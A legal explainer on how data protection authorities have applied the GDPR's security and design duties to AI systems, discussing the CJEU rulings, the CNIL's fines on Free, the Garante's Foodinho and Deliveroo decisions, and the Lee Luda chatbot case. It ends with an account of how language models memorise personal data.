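# Data protection authorities as AI safety regulators: how the duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" has been applied to AI

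## What the law requires, and who enforces it

A data protection authority is the independent public body that enforces data protection law in a country. Italy has the Garante, Ireland the Data Protection Commission (DPC), France the CNIL and the United Kingdom the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). For most of their history, these bodies dealt with customer databases, marketing lists and surveillance cameras. They now also bring cases against companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems are trained on personal data, collect more of it from their users and sometimes reveal it to other people.

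The authorities bring most of these cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not mention AI. At several points it requires whoever handles personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", but it does not define "appropriate". The phrase covers encryption, passwords, staff rules, contracts and testing. How far the duty can govern what an AI system outputs or does is still an open question. The answer depends first on whom the duty binds, what it requires and what an authority can do about a failure.

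### Controllers, processors and authorities

The law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. It has applied since May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing as any operation on such data, so even storing a chat log with a customer's name in it counts as processing.

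Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If a clinic hires a cloud firm to transcribe consultations, the clinic is the controller and the firm is its processor. Article 28 requires a written contract and allows the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. A processor that starts deciding purposes for itself becomes a controller for that processing, as the transcription firm would if it used the clinic's recordings to train its own model for its own purposes.

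An authority can demand records and other information, and it can enter premises, though some countries require a judge's permission first. Under Article 58(2), it can warn a company about processing that has not yet begun. If it finds an infringement, it can reprimand the company, order it to comply in a specified way by a specified date, limit or ban the processing, and impose a fine. A ban on processing can force a company to withdraw a product that depends on personal data.

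A company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Lawyers call this the "one-stop shop". Many large American technology firms have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish DPC leads on them. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

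### The duty to take measures

Four articles of the GDPR refer to appropriate technical and organisational measures. They differ in what the measures are for and how much a failure can cost.

| Article | Who must act | What the measures must achieve | Ceiling for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f) | Controller | Appropriate security of personal data, including against unauthorised processing and accidental loss | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
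| 24 | Controller | Compliance with the whole GDPR, and the ability to demonstrate it | None of its own |
| 25 | Controller | Data protection principles built into the processing, at the design stage and by default | €10 million or 2% |
| 32 | Controller and processor | A level of security appropriate to the risk | €10 million or 2% |

Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 together set out the security duty. Article 25 sets out the design duty. It covers every data protection principle, not only security, and gives data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs) as an example. It also requires that, by default, a product does not make a person's data accessible to an indefinite number of people without that person's intervention. Article 24 is the broadest and least specific of the four.

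Article 32(1) contains the fullest account of how to judge whether measures are appropriate, and the first factor it lists is the "state of the art". *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025) reads "appropriate" as letting a controller fit its measures to the context, and "state of the art" as ruling out measures that are outdated or insecure. The standard therefore rises as practice improves, without any amendment to Article 32. A password alone may once have been enough for remote access to a large customer database. According to Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026), the CNIL now requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code or a hardware key, for remote access to customer or user databases covering several million people. The CNIL planned to check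 this in inspections from 2026.

A controller may take cost into account, but under recital 83, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, cost should be weighed against the risks and the nature of the data. It is therefore hard to justify refusing a cheap safeguard for sensitive records. Article 24 mentions neither cost nor the state of the art.

The appropriate measures also depend on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. A newsletter's mailing list and a therapist's notes can need different protection even if they are stored on the same server.

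The last factor is the risk, of "varying likelihood and severity", to the people whose data is processed, not the risk of losses to the company. Recital 85 lists discrimination, identity theft, fraud and damage to reputation among the possible harms of a breach. Article 32(2) directs particular attention to the risks of accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of data, and of unauthorised disclosure or access.

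After the factors comes a list of four measures, which apply "as appropriate" and do not exhaust the duty:

- pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and encryption;
- the ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems and services;
- the ability to restore data promptly after an incident;
- a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating whether the measures work.

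Of the listed measures, testing is the closest to what AI developers do when they probe a model for failures before and after release. Its inclusion also means a safeguard nobody checks is weak evidence of compliance, however good it looked when the company installed it.

Ruohonen and colleagues note a debate over whether Articles 25 and 32 can be separated, because their wording is so similar. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot can publish personal data through a security failure, when an intruder gets in, or through a design failure, when its makers built it to work that way.

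### Breach reports and impact assessments

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences and the remedy. The controller must also record every breach, including those it did not have to report. If the risk to individuals is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too, in plain language, unless encryption or a similar measure had made the data unreadable.

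In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the breach notification rules as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the change as a 96-hour deadline and a focus on higher-risk incidents. The proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the Parliament in the summer of 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. For authorities that watch AI companies, the higher threshold would matter more than the extra day, because companies would no longer have to report breaches that pose some risk but not a high one.

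Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing begins whenever a type of processing, "in particular using new technologies", is likely to result in a high risk to people. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. It must review the processing when the risk changes. Under Article 36, the controller must also consult the authority before starting if the assessment indicates that the risk would be high without mitigating measures. The authority then has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it may use any of its powers, including a ban.

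The data protection impact assessment is the nearest thing in the GDPR to a check before launch. But the controller writes it and judges whether the risk is high enough to consult the authority. A company that gets either step wrong may not hear from its regulator until after release.

### Fines

Article 83 sets two maximum fines, and which one applies depends on the article an authority charges. For infringements of Article 32, and of the duties on design, breach notification and impact assessment, the maximum is the higher of €10 million and 2% of worldwide annual turnover. For infringements of Article 5, it is the higher of €20 million and 4%. Article 5(1)(f) is also a security rule, so an authority can charge the same unsecured database under either article, with either maximum. If one set of processing operations infringes several provisions, the total fine may not exceed the maximum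 for the most serious infringement.

Article 24 is in neither list of provisions that carry GDPR fines. Recital 152 leaves penalties to national law where the GDPR does not harmonise them, but an authority that wants to impose a GDPR fine must also allege a breach of another article. Article 5(2), the "accountability" principle, is the natural choice because, like Article 24, it requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, and breaches of it fall in the upper tier of fines.

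The authority considers the company's measures again when it sets the fine. Article 83(2) requires it to consider, among other things, how responsible the company was in light of the measures it had taken under Articles 25 and 32, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and how well it cooperated.

### How the Court of Justice reads a vague duty

The duty is loosely defined, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on EU law, set two limits on how it can be interpreted in December 2023. An authority cannot treat every leak as proof of a violation, and a company cannot settle the question by declaring its own measures appropriate.

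In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had entered the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it were on the internet. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation for her fear that someone might misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient. Her appeal led to the CJEU's judgment in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a journal note, describes it as the first judgment specifically on those requirements.

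The judges held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself show that the measures were inappropriate. They reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not purport to eliminate it. They also reasoned that a duty to demonstrate that one's measures were appropriate would make no sense if any breach proved they were not.

The Court then held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, and that the victim does not have to prove they were inadequate. The case was a damages claim, but the Court based this on what it called "a rule of general application", which suggests that an authority can demand the same proof.

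National courts must first identify the concrete risks and their likelihood and severity, then assess whether the measures fit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other factors in Article 32(1). The controller has some discretion, but courts must examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and their practical effect on security, not just what the controller intended. Courts need not always order an expert's report, and cannot treat one as automatically settling the question.

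Nine days earlier, in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21, the CJEU had considered what fault a fine requires. Deutsche Wohnen is a property company with about 163,000 homes. Berlin's data protection authority inspected it in 2017 and found an electronic archive of tenants' documents, with no way to tell whether the company still needed them or would ever erase them. The company replied that erasure was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million, partly for breaching the design duty in Article 25.

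The Court held that an authority can fine a company only if the company infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. It is enough that the company "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have known of the conduct, and the authority does not have to identify the employee responsible. If the company belongs to a group, the maximum fine is based on the turnover of the whole economic unit. Article 58(2) does not require intent or negligence for an order or a ban.

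The German courts did not finish dealing with the fine itself until June 2026, nearly seven years after the authority imposed it. A Berlin court upheld the fine but cut it to €900,000, about 6% of the original sum, because the company had cooperated and worked towards a compliant system (Lauwereys, 2026, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*).

### An ordinary case: Free and Free Mobile

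The French authority, the CNIL, applied the test to a system without AI when it fined two telecoms companies, Free Mobile (€27 million) and Free (€15 million), in decisions dated 8 January 2026. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), an attacker gained access in October 2024 to data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including bank account numbers for people who were customers of both companies.

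The login procedure for the virtual private network (VPN) that remote staff used was not robust enough, and the companies' means of detecting abnormal behaviour on their systems were ineffective. Carly Page (2026) reports in *AI Autopsy* that employees had no multi-factor authentication and that the intruder was inside from 28 September to 22 October. The intruder looked up subscribers through an ordinary internal customer tool, and the lookups raised no alarm because they resembled daily work. The companies learned of the intrusion when the attacker contacted them.

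The CNIL's reasoning follows the Court's. The CNIL acknowledged that nobody can eliminate every risk and asked whether the measures would have made an attack less likely or less severe, given the quantity and sensitivity of the data. It called the missing measures basic. When setting the fine, it also considered the companies' "lack of knowledge of essential security principles", a finding that fits negligence well.

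The CNIL penalised the companies for more than the weak login. Their email to customers left out information that Article 34 requires about the likely consequences and how people could protect themselves. Free Mobile had also kept data for too long. *CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile And Free For Various Breaches Of The GDPR* (Bossi Malafosse, 2026) reports that it still held data from more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, three million of them over ten years earlier. The CNIL gave both companies three months to finish their security improvements and Free Mobile six months to finish sorting and deleting old data.

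Free's €15 million fine rested only on Articles 32 and 34. Both are in the lower tier, so the fine could exceed €10 million only because 2% of turnover did. Breaching the security duty can be expensive even in the lower tier. Enforcement Tracker's *FREE MOBILE* ranked the larger fine 27th among the 3,072 GDPR fines in its database.

### From security to model behaviour

The failings the CNIL found at Free were all in the controls around the data, namely the login, the monitoring and the deletion schedule. With an AI system, the model's behaviour also needs supervising, meaning what it outputs or does in response to inputs.

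In 2023 Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued that data protection authorities were already de facto regulators of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The idea has since become common among lawyers and in the trade press. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*, for example, presents the GDPR as "a de facto enforcement framework for AI". In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's authorities together, urged governments to give them a formal role enforcing the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI. One weakness is the authorities' limited capacity. In IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*, Vincenzo Tiani, also of the Future of Privacy Forum, expected them to lean on consumer groups and the media because they have limited resources and very many AI products to oversee. In Tech Policy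 Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes*, Zanfir-Fortuna singled out another weakness, the lack of a federal privacy law in the United States, where many of the largest developers are.

It is easy to show that data protection authorities act against AI companies, but harder to show whether they govern how models behave by doing so. Much of the answer depends on the wording of the security duty.

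Some of that wording helps the authorities. A chatbot that gives one user another user's address has disclosed personal data without authorisation, which can be a breach under the GDPR whether the weak point was a database or a model. Article 32 covers "processing systems and services", and a model that handles personal data is plainly part of these. The CJEU's insistence on practical effects also helps. An instruction telling a model not to disclose personal data is a measure, and a court would have to ask whether it works in practice. Regular testing would then have to include attempts to make the model disclose the data despite the instruction.

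The duty protects only personal data. A model may explain how to make a poison, or encourage a despairing user to self-harm, without disclosing anything about anyone. If a model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, that looks like a problem of accuracy, which is a separate principle in Article 5, and is not obviously a breach of security. The duty also binds only controllers and processors. A developer that hands over a finished model and never handles its customers' data may be neither with respect to the customers' use of the model.

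The factors in Article 32(1) can also favour leniency. Where nobody has a reliable defence against some way of manipulating a model, prevention is beyond the state of the art, and a company could argue that partial measures were appropriate. The requirement of fault also favours leniency, since it is hard to call a developer negligent for behaviour that truly surprised it. Negligence is easier to show once the developer, or anyone else, has published the weakness. Article 32(4) was plainly written with employees in mind, as it obliges controllers to ensure that any "natural person" under their authority handles data only on instructions. A software agent with the same access as an employee is not a natural person, so an authority would have to rely on the general duty in Article 32(1).

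The design duty in Article 25 is broader, because an authority can enforce it without finding a breach of security. It need only find that a product's makers failed to build in principles such as accuracy or data minimisation. Article 24 covers the whole GDPR, so it is the easiest of the four provisions to apply to a model's behaviour, but it is the only one that cannot be the sole basis for a fine.

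## Employers, a bank and public bodies that used AI

An organisation can be responsible under the GDPR for an AI system it did not build. A company that ranks its workers with a supplier's software is still the controller of their data and must take the appropriate measures itself.

In two early cases in 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered food delivery platforms to check periodically whether their algorithms produced correct results. Such checks concern how a system behaves and are close to what AI developers call evaluation. The Garante based the order on Article 22, which deals with automated decisions, although it also found both platforms in breach of Article 32, the security article.

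### How Foodinho ranked its riders

Foodinho is the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform. Its riders got work by booking one-hour slots in an app. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), riders with higher scores saw the calendar earlier, and the slots filled up as they booked. Customers' ratings made up 15% of the score, ratings from restaurants and shops 5%, working at times of high demand 35%, and the number of orders delivered 10%. The other 35% measured what Foodinho called productivity, which included checking in on time and accepting an order within 30 seconds.

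A second algorithm, called Jarvis, then assigned orders to the riders in each slot, based on their location, their vehicle type, and the pick-up and delivery addresses. Foodinho never fully explained how Jarvis worked, although the Garante asked. The score was simpler, a formula with weights that the company had chosen. Article 22 does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so it can apply to the score even though many people would hesitate to call it AI.

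Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One exception is for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Article 22(3) still requires a company that relies on this exception to take suitable measures to protect people. At a minimum, the company must let them reach a human being, give their view and contest the decision.

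Foodinho argued that its decisions were not fully automated, because its staff set the parameters. Garante Privacy replied that decisions can still be automated when staff set the parameters in advance. Staff could correct a score by hand if a rider complained about a bad rating, but ratings were only one of the inputs. The Garante accepted that the contract exception applied, but found that Foodinho had provided none of the safeguards that the exception requires.

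The Garante then went beyond the three safeguards named in Article 22(3). It faulted Foodinho for having no "technical and organisational measures" to verify periodically that the algorithms' results were correct and accurate, or to minimise the risk of distorted or discriminatory effects. Article 32 uses the same phrase, but here the Garante was drawing on recital 71, the part of the GDPR's preamble that explains Article 22 and calls for measures to correct inaccuracies, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Breaches of Article 22 also carry a higher maximum fine than breaches of Article 32.

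The Garante also found that only negative feedback affected the score, and that Foodinho had nothing in place to stop people from using ratings improperly or to discriminate.

### What the Garante ordered in 2021

The findings under Articles 25, 32 and 35 mostly concerned the handling of data around the algorithm. Under Article 32, the Garante objected that any authorised operator could by default open the records of riders in every country where Glovo worked, inside and outside the EU. Under Article 25, it objected that staff could move freely between order records and riders' messages, whether or not they needed both. More than 600 people had full access to riders' data.

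Foodinho had not carried out the impact assessment that Article 35 requires. It handed over an undated preliminary assessment in English, which named the UK's ICO as the authority to consult and contained only "N/A" in the section on measures to reduce risk. Foodinho argued that an app with location tracking was not a "new technology", but the Garante pointed out that the company itself had described its way of running deliveries as innovative.

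The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It took into account that the company had made a loss in 2019, had since limited staff access by territory, and had cooperated only in part.

Besides fining Foodinho, the authority ordered it to change how it handled data, including its privacy notices, retention periods and staff access. Foodinho also had to adopt measures to verify periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate, partly to minimise the risk of errors. It had to adopt measures against improper and discriminatory use of ratings, and to check for such use again whenever it changed how the algorithm used feedback. It had 60 days to start each task and another 90 to finish.

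In these instructions, the Garante did not specify a method, an acceptable error rate or an interval between checks, and it did not require an outside examiner. It is unclear what counts as a correct ranking, because a score can follow the company's formula exactly and still shut out riders who cannot work at the busiest hours. Foodinho also had to report on its compliance within 90 days, about two months before its deadline for finishing the checks.

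### Deliveroo, and the problem of the foreign parent

Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* called the Foodinho decision the first of its kind on the algorithmic management of gig workers. The second came within weeks, on 22 July 2021, when the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists nearly the same breaches as in Foodinho, including those of Articles 22(3), 25, 32 and 35.

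Deliveroo had scored its riders on attendance, penalising those who booked a session and did not log in and rewarding those who worked in the busiest sessions. The company said it had abandoned the booking system in November 2020, but did not explain how it had assigned orders since then. The Garante reasoned that, unless Deliveroo assigned orders at random, the algorithm must still be using some priority criteria. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the Garante ordered Deliveroo, too, to adopt measures to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate.

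Deliveroo argued that its foreign parent ran the app independently, and Foodinho argued that the impact assessment was the job of its foreign parent, Glovo. The Garante rejected both arguments because each Italian company used the platform to manage its own riders. Other cases could be decided differently. Italy's highest ordinary court, the Corte di Cassazione, held in *Ordinanza n. 27189 del 22/09/2023* (2023), a ruling on the data of riders working in Italy, that whether a foreign parent directs the processing or the local company carries it out itself is a question of fact.

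The companies' complaint had some merit. Foodinho had told the inspectors that it could only enter local parameters and could not modify the algorithm that assigned orders. If it verified the results as required, it could therefore detect a fault in Jarvis but would have to ask its parent company to repair it. Any business that rents a model from a large developer is in much the same position.

### The return to Foodinho

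The Garante's inspectors visited Foodinho again in December 2022. Press reports prompted the new investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022, and the platform had then disconnected his account. Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account manually so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had sent an automatic deactivation message by mistake.

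The inspections grew into a review of the whole platform, which had 36,545 riders active since January 2022. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts 53,861 times. The score now had four components, which covered the previous 28 days and were weighted differently from city to city. In Florence, deliveries counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work at times of high demand for 17% and missed bookings for 5%. In Rome and Milan some slots filled every day, so a rider with a low score could lose work.

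The Garante charged many of the same articles as in 2021.

| Article | Finding in 2021 | Finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 22(3), automated decisions | No human review, no means of contesting decisions, no checks on results | No suitable safeguards for the score, the assignment of orders, account blocks and some disconnections |
| 25, design | Staff could reach more data on riders than their work required | An invented rating attached to every rider, and unnecessary data sent to outside firms |
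| 32, security | Operators could open riders' records from every country | Staff of Glovo companies abroad could see the phone number and position of riders in Italy |
| 35, impact assessment | None | One for facial recognition only, and a later one that left out the risks of automated decisions |

Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people were involved in its decisions. The experts had found 198 manual changes in a week across Italy, which Garante Privacy considered far too few for a platform with thousands of riders. To study deactivations, the experts had searched the database only for records with a staff member's email address attached, so they could not have found an account that the system had deactivated by itself. The Garante found this flaw by reading the database query, although data protection authorities are often said to lack technical capacity.

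The invented rating is the clearest example of the design duty being applied to a system's output. Glovo's platform generated a second rating for a business model not used in Italy. Since 2021 it had given every Italian rider the same value, 4.5, and Foodinho learned of this only during the inspection. The Garante considered the rating unnecessary and inaccurate personal data, and found that its presence breached Article 25. It also considered Foodinho seriously negligent for not knowing about it, because complex technology requires adequate checks. The same reasoning could apply to any organisation that installs a system without finding out what it does.

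Foodinho also used facial recognition to confirm that the person delivering was the account holder. It suspended the system in July 2022 because bugs could have blocked riders without justification, and later brought it back in stages. The Garante doubted that the system was reliable, but banned it because no Italian law authorised the use of workers' biometric data for this purpose, so even a system that worked perfectly would have been unlawful.

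The security breach concerned a live map and had little to do with the algorithms. Until February 2024, staff of Glovo companies in other countries could use the map to see where riders in Italy were. The Garante had given Foodinho credit in 2021 for closing a similar gap.

### Whether anyone checked the tests

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. It counted the 2021 decision against the company, finding that Foodinho had made no significant change to its processing of riders' data since then. It again ordered the company to verify the algorithms' results, with the same deadlines of 60 and 90 days. The lack of change and the need to repeat the order more than three years later are strong evidence that the first order failed.

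The new list went somewhat further. Foodinho had to train the staff who review automated decisions and make sure they could disregard the algorithm's output, so that they would not simply follow it. It also had to check twice a year which staff had access to riders' data across borders. It had to delete the biometric data, and to turn off location tracking when the app was running in the background.

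In November 2023 the labour section of the Palermo tribunal declared that the score's components for deliveries, high-demand hours and missed bookings were discriminatory. It told Foodinho to adopt a plan to remove their effects. The court relied on anti-discrimination law and did not need the GDPR, but a proper check for discriminatory effects after the 2021 order might have caught the same problem.

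No public account has been found of the checks ordered in 2024 or of those ordered at Deliveroo. The dispute over the algorithm has continued in the labour courts. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), an Italian trade union's handbook, includes a Palermo judgment of December 2025 confirming that Glovo had engaged in anti-union conduct in a case about the transparency of its algorithm. Unions and riders have reason to keep asking what the system does, and can do so without waiting for an inspection.

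### Budapest Bank and the emotions of callers

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank over software that analysed recordings of customer service calls for keywords and signs of the caller's emotional state. Staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back.

Unlike Foodinho, the bank had carried out an impact assessment, which found that the risk was high. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. That ground depends on telling people about the processing and letting them object. The bank told callers that it recorded the calls, but not that software would analyse their voices for emotion. Callers could therefore hardly object to the analysis, and the safeguards did not work in practice.

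The case shows how little an impact assessment does by itself. The bank identified the risk correctly and went ahead without effective protection.

The authority's case concerned the bank's use of the recordings, its legal ground for using them and what it told customers. The case did not depend on whether the software read emotions correctly. But an output such as the label "angry", like a rider's score, is itself personal data when it is attached to an identifiable person, so the GDPR's rules on accuracy and purpose apply to it.

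### Staff who paste personal data into chatbots

Foodinho and Budapest Bank chose the systems they used, but an organisation can also end up using AI because an employee pastes a customer's letter into a public chatbot to get a summary. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that this can be a personal data breach. It had received several reports. In one case, an employee of a GP practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. In another, an employee of a telecoms company had entered a file containing customers' addresses.

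An unauthorised disclosure is a breach even if no hacker is involved. The pasted text goes to the chatbot's provider, which may store it and, depending on the terms of the account, use it to train models. An employer that has no contract with the provider under Article 28 has no control over what the provider does with the text. According to the Dutch authority, the disclosure is a breach if the employee acts against the employer's rules. If the employer allows the practice, it may not be a breach, but it will often be unlawful for other reasons.

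Public bodies face the same problem with highly sensitive files. If a council's social worker pastes notes about a family into a public chatbot, the council will probably have to report the breach. But it may have no record of what the social worker pasted, especially if they used a personal account or phone. It would then struggle to tell the authority how many people the breach affected.

Article 32(4), the rule on staff instructions, suits this situation well. But a written ban that staff routinely ignore would be unlikely to pass the CJEU's test of practical effect. An employer can also block public chatbots on its network, provide an approved one under a proper contract, train its staff and check for large uploads. Providing an approved chatbot probably matters most, because staff who have no lawful way to get a summary will be tempted to use a public chatbot.

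These measures all control what goes into the chatbot, and the Dutch warning did not address what comes out. If a chatbot's summary wrongly states that a parent has a criminal record and the social worker puts it on file, the council holds inaccurate personal data. Blocking public chatbots would not prevent this if the approved tool made the same mistake.

No decision from 2025 or 2026 is known to have applied Article 32 directly to an organisation's use of AI, though careless use of chatbots would be a natural subject for one. An authority bringing such a case could draw on ordinary security enforcement. The CNIL faulted Free for failing to detect abnormal activity on its systems, and monitoring can detect a stream of case files leaving a council's network for a public chatbot.

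## Lee Luda and models that repeat personal data

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) disclosed personal data in its replies. ScatterLab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The company suspended the service in January 2021, after complaints about discriminatory remarks.

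Users had also found other people's details in its replies. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) records names, nicknames and home addresses. Bank account numbers reportedly appeared as well, according to Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*

### Where the replies came from

ScatterLab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the emotions in people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company used those conversations in two ways. It trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, mobile numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a response database, and programmed the chatbot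 to reply by selecting one of them.

Each reply from Lee Luda was therefore a line that a real person had once typed to somebody else. The trained model only chose among lines stored in a database, although people often cite the case as an example of AI revealing its training data. It could reveal an address by choosing a line that contained one. ScatterLab could have stopped a particular address from reappearing by deleting that line from the database, which a developer cannot do when the model itself has memorised the address.

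### What the Commission penalised

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It ordered ScatterLab to take corrective measures and pay a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. The total of 103.3 million won (about US$92,900) was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company used.

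Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists eight violations, none of which is a breach of a security duty.

| Where | Violations |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent; processing information about sex lives without separate consent; keeping the data of members who had left; failing to delete or separately store the data of users inactive for over a year; failing to inform users clearly and obtain consent |
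| Lee Luda | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent; using KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which the company had collected them |
| GitHub, a site where developers share code | Publishing supposedly pseudonymised data that could identify people |

The GitHub violation is the closest to an ordinary leak. From October 2019 to January 2021, ScatterLab shared AI models on GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and their relationships with each other. The Commission charged this violation under the Act's rules on pseudonymised data.

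The Commission treated the chatbot's disclosures as a matter of consent. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and ScatterLab took logging in as agreement. *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석* (Park, 2021), a case note by a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, explains that the Commission disagreed because users could not have expected a service that might reveal their conversations to strangers, and so had not consented to one.

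That reasoning was enough to condemn the whole project, so the Commission did not have to decide the harder question of what ScatterLab would have had to do to keep users' addresses out of the replies if the users had given valid consent. Park doubts that any company can find and remove every piece of personal data in free text, and suggests that the law should not punish a failure to do so without intent or gross negligence. The argument has some force when a company misses a nickname among billions of messages, but less for ScatterLab, which the Commission found had taken no steps to find or remove personal data.

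The users then sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them. It rejected ScatterLab's arguments that the company had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that the awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won a person and that the company appealed. At 400,000 won each, awards to 259 claimants would exceed the Commission's entire penalty.

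### How a model comes to store a record

Most current chatbots compose their replies using a language model, which calculates which word is likely to come next. In training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that word a little more probable. Over billions of passages, most of these adjustments add up to general patterns, such as the usual form of a postal address.

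The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to test privacy software, uses faces to explain the difference between generalising and memorising. A model that generalises has learned what a face looks like, while one that memorises has learned the exact face of individual no. 4589.

Suppose an address is ten words long. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.1, it will produce the whole address about once in ten billion attempts. If training has raised each probability to 0.9, the model will produce the address about 35% of the time. Nobody could find the address by searching the model's parameters for text, but a user who types the words that precede it in the training data may well receive it.

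Several conditions make this more likely:

- **Repetition.** Each copy of a passage in the training data pushes the parameters in the same direction again. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, notes that memorisation still occurs after developers remove some of the duplicates.
- **Rarity.** A person whose details resemble nobody else's does not blend into a general pattern, so the model tends to memorise unusual records early.
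- **Size.** A model with many parameters relative to its training data has room for individual records. Larger models also reproduce more than smaller ones.
- **Further training on private material.** Developers often adapt a general model to a task with a smaller, specialised dataset. If that dataset consists of patient notes, the model can memorise those too.

Developers can delete duplicates, remove names or replace them with codes, and stop training earlier. They can also use differential privacy, a family of methods that usually adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

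### A leak without an intruder

The attacker who took data from the telecoms company Free had to get past a login and then look up subscribers. An ordinary user may get a memorised record from a model just by asking a question, and may do so unintentionally. Locking the training database does not prevent this, because the model already holds the information in another form. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone with a copy can question the model without the filters on the developer's own service.

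It is also harder to establish what has leaked. A model can invent a plausible address, so a company that finds one in a chat log has to check whether it came from the training data. The company cannot easily estimate the scale of the leak for a breach notification either. It can count the rows copied from a database, but what a model will reveal depends partly on questions nobody has asked yet.

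### When a model counts as anonymous

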